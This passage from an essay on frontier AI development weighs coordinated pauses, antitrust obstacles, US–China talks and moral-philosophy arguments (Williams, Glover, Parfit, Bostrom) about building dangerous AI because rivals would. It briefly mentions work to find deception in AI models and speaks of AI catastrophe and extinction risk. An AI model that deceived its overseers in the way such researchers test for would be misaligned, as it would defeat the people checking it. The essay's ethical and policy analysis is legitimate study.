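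Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that this could work because training needs so much infrastructure and so few companies dominate chip production. AI companies could also keep selling access to their existing models, so a pause would cost the economy much less.

However, the chips already in data centres would need monitoring or replacement, and a country that hid some of them would have an advantage. Inference-only chips could also help with training. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding its successes. Inference-only chips could generate those attempts, so anyone who cheated would need fewer forbidden chips.

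Inspections could also help a rival country spy. To check what a data centre is doing, inspectors may need to see things its owner wants to hide, such as training methods or government work. This is a reason to prefer checks that reveal only how much computing a data centre does.

### Antitrust law and distrust

American companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could easily look like one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

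An agreement between AI developers to stop might break antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept the danger of competition as a defense. An AI company that said the race was too dangerous to continue would be making much the same argument.

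One practical advantage of Irving's plan is that a company pausing alone avoids the antitrust risk of making an agreement with competitors. Companies that want to act together can ask the Justice Department whether it would object, or ask Congress for an exemption. A law that set the same limit for everyone, like Amodei's 60 to 90 days, would avoid most of the antitrust problem because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

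Legal permission wouldn't make the companies trust one another. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted it, and outsiders can struggle to tell whether the rest of a company will act on what its chief executive says. After Hassabis spoke in favour of a coordinated pause, Sébastien Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, answered a post supporting a coordinated slowdown with a cartoon of a character pointing a rifle at somebody in a PauseAI hat. Shapira complained that this left everyone guessing whether Hassabis spoke for the company. The cartoon may have been only a bad joke, but a rival deciding whether to give up its lead would want a firmer commitment than an interview.

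### Where the governments stand

The American government can delay powerful models and has done so. In July, the Financial Times journalist Joe Miller, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described the White House as using emergency powers to stall the most advanced ones. But Sriram Krishnan, Trump's departing AI adviser, told Miller that the president would never create a formal licensing system. Without one, the government can still stop particular releases case by case, but companies have no rule to plan around.

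On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company can train models. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

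A single auditor that checked several companies could still confirm to each that the others had paused, without revealing their secrets. The accord would then provide part of what a conditional pause needs, but only if the companies gave the auditor that job and enough access to do it.

Talks between the United States and China have made less progress than Plan A requires. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the two sides planned another exchange by November. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Xi had opposed loss of control in his July speech. But Nautilus reported this autumn that neither government has been willing to slow AI through regulation. Trump was still rejecting international rules when he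 spoke in Shenzhen on 19 November.

An incident channel is far less than a treaty, but it could help to start one. Alexander's supporter imagined two governments that had agreed in advance on a red line, so that a serious warning would lead to a pause instead of an argument about what had happened. Washington and Beijing can now pass on such a warning, but they haven't agreed on what either would do after receiving one.

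## Is it permissible to build something dangerous because someone else would?

The debate over whether to stop or continue is mostly about results, such as how much safety work a pause or a lead would allow. But a company could expect good results from building a dangerous system and still have no right to build it. The fifth premise of the inevitability argument is that acting on the other four is morally permissible. In the 1970s, philosophers argued over a very similar claim about work on chemical weapons.

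### George's job offer

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case in 1973 as part of an attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one has the best results overall. This account of the case follows *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, God and the Good Life's abridged version of his text for students.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find a job, so his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

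A utilitarian says that George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams doubted this answer. He complained that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. He was rejecting the doctrine that people are responsible for things that others do, which Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls "negative responsibility".

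Williams connected this responsibility with integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, but a utilitarian asks him to treat it as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against a salary. A zealot decides how George lives if George must drop his commitments whenever the zealot would do something worse.

In Williams's other case, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free, and if he refuses, all twenty die. Williams said the answer is less obvious than utilitarians think, but he didn't say that Jim should refuse.

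A developer who builds a risky AI to prevent a riskier one is in some ways like Jim. But Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, and the captives are begging him to accept. Developers don't know what their rivals' systems will do, and they haven't asked the people whose lives they would be risking.

George's case also fits an AI researcher better than an AI company. If George takes the job, the zealot doesn't get it. But when a careful company starts building AI, it adds another laboratory without replacing its careless rivals. An engineer who joins an AI team may keep a zealous candidate out of that job, as George would, although the candidate can always join another company.

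### When an act seems to make no difference

Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's reply in an essay published in English in 1975 and in Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observed that if this excuses the scientist, it excuses almost anything, because someone will always be willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did, would find the excuse very hard to refute.

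Glover began with acts that seem too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits have moral doubts. There are a hundred beans on each plate, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers have again lost all their lunches.

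Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice, which he called the principle of divisibility. If a hundred engineers join frontier companies and together bring a dangerous system 100 days closer, each is responsible for about one of those days.

Other outcomes, such as election results, are all or nothing. Glover accepted that an extra vote for a candidate who would win by a thousand anyway has no direct effect on the result. A single company can change the probability and the date of an AI catastrophe, because both are matters of degree, even if the catastrophe itself may seem all or nothing.

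Even when effects come in jumps, people rarely know whether their own act will cause one. Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which many people together do harm but no individual seems to make any difference. One reply is to work out the expected effect. If rivals bring their plans forward by 100 days for every hundred engineers a competitor hires, a new engineer has roughly a one in a hundred chance of setting off the jump, so joining still brings those plans forward by a day on average. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, call this kind of reply the most promising one for people who judge acts by their consequences, but argue that it falls short.

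Glover then turned to the scientist whose replacement really would do the same work, and looked for side effects that the excuse ignores:

- The scientist could do something useful instead, whereas the other applicants probably wouldn't choose their work for its social value.
- Turning the job down on principle might slightly improve the moral climate in science. He could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
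- If he took the job and deliberately worked slowly, he would have to deceive people constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

Glover paid special attention to what he called spirals, in which one person's act influences others, whose acts influence more people. A currency can collapse this way, because each person who stops buying it reduces everyone else's confidence. He thought people underestimate spirals partly because nobody can tell where one will begin or how quickly it will grow. The race effect can be a spiral, since a new competitor may prompt the others to spend more, which attracts more competitors.

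These objections don't always defeat the excuse. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. In that case, the balance of consequences might favour taking the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises Glover's view: an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but such acts are rarer than they look.

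This exception applies much less to the founders of AI companies. Williams thought George's choice wasn't public enough to set much of a precedent. But investors, engineers and rivals all heard OpenAI and Anthropic announce that people who feared AI should build it, so the founders' choice was more likely to set one.

### What people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of one person's act. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes nothing worse by itself.

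This matters if two companies would each finish a fatal system in the same month. Each can say that its decision made no difference to who died, but together they have killed everyone. Parfit's principle applies less clearly to George, because if he takes the zealot's place in the laboratory, the zealot does nothing wrong there.

Parfit added a complication that a careful developer could use. One man poisons a victim, who will soon die in pain. A second man can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that also kills the victim immediately and painlessly. He does it because the victim is about to die anyway. Parfit doesn't blame the second man. In Parfit's view, the people who harm the victim are the smallest group who would have spared him by acting differently. That group is the poisoner alone, because the second man would not have killed the victim if the poisoner hadn't poisoned him.

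A careful developer could similarly say that it is building only because a careless one is, and would stop at once if the other did. If this is true, most of the blame falls on the careless developer. But each developer may be building only because the other is. In that case, either could have prevented the harm by stopping, and neither is in the position of the second man.

### Three defences that sound alike

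"Someone else would do it" can mean "I make no difference", "I am better than my replacement" or "I am forced".

A company can't say both that its entry makes no difference and that its work will make the world safer. If its entry changes nothing, at best nobody can blame it for building. But the inevitability argument is that humanity needs the company to build, and a company that changes nothing has no reason to think that.

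The inevitability argument holds only if the company is better than its replacement. That depends on who the replacement would be, how much more careless it would be, and whether the careful company would displace it or merely join it. In Williams's story, the older chemist is sure that George's replacement will have no scruples and thinks the replacement will probably push the research harder. Developers and their employees rarely know as much about who would replace them.

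The defence that someone less careful would do the work instead may be weakest at the companies where people use it most. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so if one of them turns down a job there, another worried person will probably take it. A careful person would make more difference at a company that few careful people want to join, provided its managers would listen.

Being forced to build something dangerous is different from building it because someone else would. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo reports that some people building AI want an external force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own. They may sincerely feel this way, but they have more choice than someone acting at gunpoint, who has no acceptable alternative. A company that stops loses customers, staff and money, and its founders might lose control of it.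 These are heavy losses, but people often have to accept heavy losses to avoid endangering others. Even real compulsion would only make the company less blameworthy for building, and wouldn't make building a good idea.

Häggström's essay *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) gives several reasons why companies keep developing advanced AI, including the belief that somebody else would do it otherwise, distrust of other companies and commercial pressure. He warns that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. He compares the combination of "someone else will" and commercial pressure to always choosing the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma.

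### If every careful developer reasons this way

A familiar moral test is to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes Richard Hare's version, in which anyone who makes a moral claim about himself must be equally willing to make it about anyone else in a similar position. So a developer who says "I may build this because I am careful" must say the same of every developer in that position.

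A rule that developers may build dangerous AI when they are much safer than whoever would otherwise build it might permit only one company in the world to build. But developers can only act on their beliefs about how safe they are, so the rule they would follow in practice is "build if you believe you are much safer than the others". Rivals can all believe that of themselves, and then all of them will build.

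Glover discusses a challenge to such tests from the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of an act has to cover everything that affects its results, including what other people will do. The question about the weapons scientist then becomes "What if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would take it otherwise?" This version of the test gives the same answer as looking at one scientist's choice, so it adds nothing.

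Other philosophers tried to limit which facts about other people the description may include, so that the test gives different answers. Glover replied that ignoring those facts can lead to much worse results. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be the only one to do so. He thought this could be noble but could also get the country destroyed. People who oppose a unilateral pause have a similar worry.

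In a race, whether other developers build depends partly on the rule they follow. In a stag hunt between two companies, for example, each builds if it expects the other to build and waits if it expects the other to wait. "Someone else would do it" can therefore be true because enough developers accept it as a reason to build.

### Buterin's comparison with nationalist racing

Vitalik Buterin uses a similar test in his November 2026 essay against Alexander's Plan C, a position he says he holds with only medium confidence. He compares the plan to an American technology entrepreneur's post, which he calls openly domineering and jingoistic. Buterin says the two "amount to basically the exact same thing", although Alexander's plan sounds wise and careful by comparison. The argument in both is that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and we should therefore build it before the bad guys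 do.

He bases his objection on moral ideas that he learned from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. One is to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Another is to prefer "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right. Logical debate is one, at least in ideal conditions, because true claims are easier to prove. Violence and rhetoric work equally well for people who are wrong.

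A race to build AI isn't asymmetric in this sense, since chips and money help whoever has them. It may even favour less careful developers, because precautions take time. A careful company might recruit better people, as Amodei believes, but that advantage would have to outweigh the time it spends on safety.

Buterin thinks being good takes more than being unselfish. People on both sides of a conflict may sincerely believe they are right and make real sacrifices for their side. If this is normal, someone who crushes opponents for a just cause may do as much damage as a selfish person would. Buterin thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has moved from seeking large coalitions to seeking small ones, and that both versions of racing come from this change.

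This is a critic's reading of Plan C, and Alexander wouldn't accept the comparison. He would rather have a global pause, and his fallback ends with the careful companies pausing development to make their AI safe. A nationalist who wants American dominance may want neither. If Plan C worked as intended, it could turn out very differently from a plan for domination.

Buterin's argument is stronger for the period before then. Under both plans, people build as fast as they can now. A Chinese developer can see the chips and the new models, but has little reason to rely on a promise to stop later. The two plans may therefore provoke much the same response, even though their supporters want different things.

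### Judging one's own trustworthiness

In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person then effectively decides for everybody. Suppose ten scientists could each publish a discovery that would do harm, and each has a 15% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would help. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them publishes.

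Bostrom and his co-authors recommended relying less on one's own judgment in such cases. The scientists could discuss the decision, follow the majority, or publish only if a typical member of the group would. A scientist who can't consult anyone could ask what she would believe if she knew she was the most optimistic of the ten.

The curse applies more to building a dangerous AI than to pausing alone, because one developer can create the danger but can't stop everyone else from creating it. Several companies have decided to build, but that is weaker evidence against an optimist's mistake than supporters of building might claim, because the companies didn't judge independently. Each counted the others' work as a reason for its own, and people who thought that nobody should build powerful AI were unlikely to found companies to build it.

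The same problem affects a developer's view of itself. Suppose one developer in five would build a much safer system than the rest. Every developer in that safer fifth believes this about itself, but so do 80% of the others. A developer with this belief would then have only a 24% chance of being right.

In the earlier example of a careful company and its careless rival, the safe system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the unsafe one had a 50% chance. A developer whose only evidence that it is careful is its own belief should put the risk from its own system at about 40%. Building would then leave a total risk of 52%, slightly more than the 50% for staying out. If the developer trusted itself completely, it would calculate a total risk of only 28%. An outside test could change the answer. If safe developers always pass the test and only 10% of the others do, a developer that passes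 has a 76% chance of being safe, and building would leave a total risk of about 36%.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who have put a lot of time into building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. He wants people without money or power at stake to take part in any decision that risks a disaster. Where possible, he would also seek the widest legitimate authority for such decisions, including from the legislature, the public and people abroad.

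Saunders sometimes imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s and hoped that he would have left the Manhattan Project, as Rotblat did. He doubted that he could rely on doing whatever seemed best at the time, because his picture of the world might be wrong and the people around him might have influenced it. So he wrote eight principles meant to work even if he was mistaken. He thinks a developer that races should write down in advance what would make it stop, and keep checking whether its rival is really close, so that it doesn't race against an imagined threat. It should also seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. If the developer can't keep to its principles, he thinks the safest default for an employee is to leave.

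He also describes a discussion at OpenAI about its safety framework, whose first draft didn't say whether the company would release systems at the "Critical" risk level. A senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and others objected, and the company promised not to release systems at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive would still decide whether a system was safe enough.

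### Risking other people's lives

Häggström begins his essay with a family in a taxi. A bridge is opening in front of them, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. An AI company offers the world much more than five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four and, unlike the driver, doesn't ask for permission first.

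The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name their "Faust parameter," the highest chance of human extinction they would accept for the benefits of continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each release. If each new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than even.

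Even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. But he puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, too high for that disagreement to matter much, and thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is low.

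People have knowingly taken such a chance once before. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on the question still recommended more work. Saunders could accept the test only because the evidence against ignition was so strong, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world would probably have been too high.

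Consent is a hard standard to apply to AI. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment, but Häggström notes that hardly any large project could go ahead if everyone on Earth could veto a technology that affects them. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such consent would be necessary even if nothing went wrong, because the companies plan to transform work and much of the rest of society.

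A developer could reply that people would consent if they understood the alternatives. In the earlier example, building cuts their total risk from 50% to 28%, and most people would choose 28%. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient on similar grounds, but only when they can't ask, and an AI company could ask the public or its representatives. Polls suggest that most Americans want development to slow down. People would also have reason to doubt figures from a company that profits if they say yes.

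Saunders would require consent and also benefits much larger than the harms. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms can't justify a serious risk to others, because the estimates may be wrong, but benefits ten times as large perhaps could. In the example, the company's own system adds 10 percentage points of risk and reduces the risk from its rival by 32 points, so the benefit is about three times the harm. For the benefit to be ten times the harm, the risk from the company's own system would have to be about 3% or less.

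Zvi Mowshowitz also says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. He isn't a deontologist, someone who judges acts by moral rules instead of only by results, but he thinks building such a thing is plainly evil by a deontologist's standards. He accepts that a person might weigh the harms and benefits and do it anyway, but he thinks that person shouldn't pretend the act is innocent.

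Mowshowitz particularly objects to Alexander's parallel between building frontier AI and using it. He sees it as another form of "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will", which he fully rejects. Glover's principle of divisibility helps compare building AI with using it. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot contributes $60 a quarter, about one part in 170 million of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. That share isn't zero, but a researcher who makes the next model possible is responsible for far more.

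### The victims of refusing

People who judge acts by their consequences have a serious reply to this, which is that if a careful person refuses and someone worse takes over, the refusal harms other people. For example, someone whose job is to find deception in AI models may quit with a clear conscience, but her replacement may miss a flaw that she would have caught.

If building really cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 28%, refusing to build would mean about 1.8 billion more expected deaths. A company that refused because it didn't want to be responsible would have to explain to those people why avoiding responsibility mattered more than their lives.

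Glover made this complaint about a principle he took from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me. He admired people who live by it, but thought that people of admirable character can still make wrong choices. A man in Jim's position who couldn't bring himself to shoot would be showing a fine quality that had too strong a hold on him. Glover was much harsher about an imaginary Jim who refuses because he has read Williams's article and wants to keep his integrity, even though nineteen more people will die.

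Williams's partial answer is that the captain and his soldiers would be the ones killing the captives. Likewise, a reckless AI company would be responsible for its own catastrophe. But whoever is to blame, the deaths would still give a careful person a reason to hesitate before refusing, and Williams himself allowed that it might be right for Jim to shoot.

But this reply, including its figure of 1.8 billion, holds only if the rival really is that dangerous, the company is safer and the system would protect people. Those who refuse to build can also help in other ways. The deception researcher could test models for a government, and a company that stopped could campaign for limits on everyone. Building should be compared with the best of these alternatives.

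Anyone who justifies building by its consequences must also count the effects of giving that justification in public. Glover considers the objection that if people generally felt free to do bad things that "make no difference", the results would be disastrous. He answers that a moral view can consistently tell its followers to act on it in secret, as long as this doesn't happen too often. Companies that publish their reasons to win over staff, investors and lawmakers can't use that answer. If their example persuades less careful people to build too, the companies must count the harm those people do.
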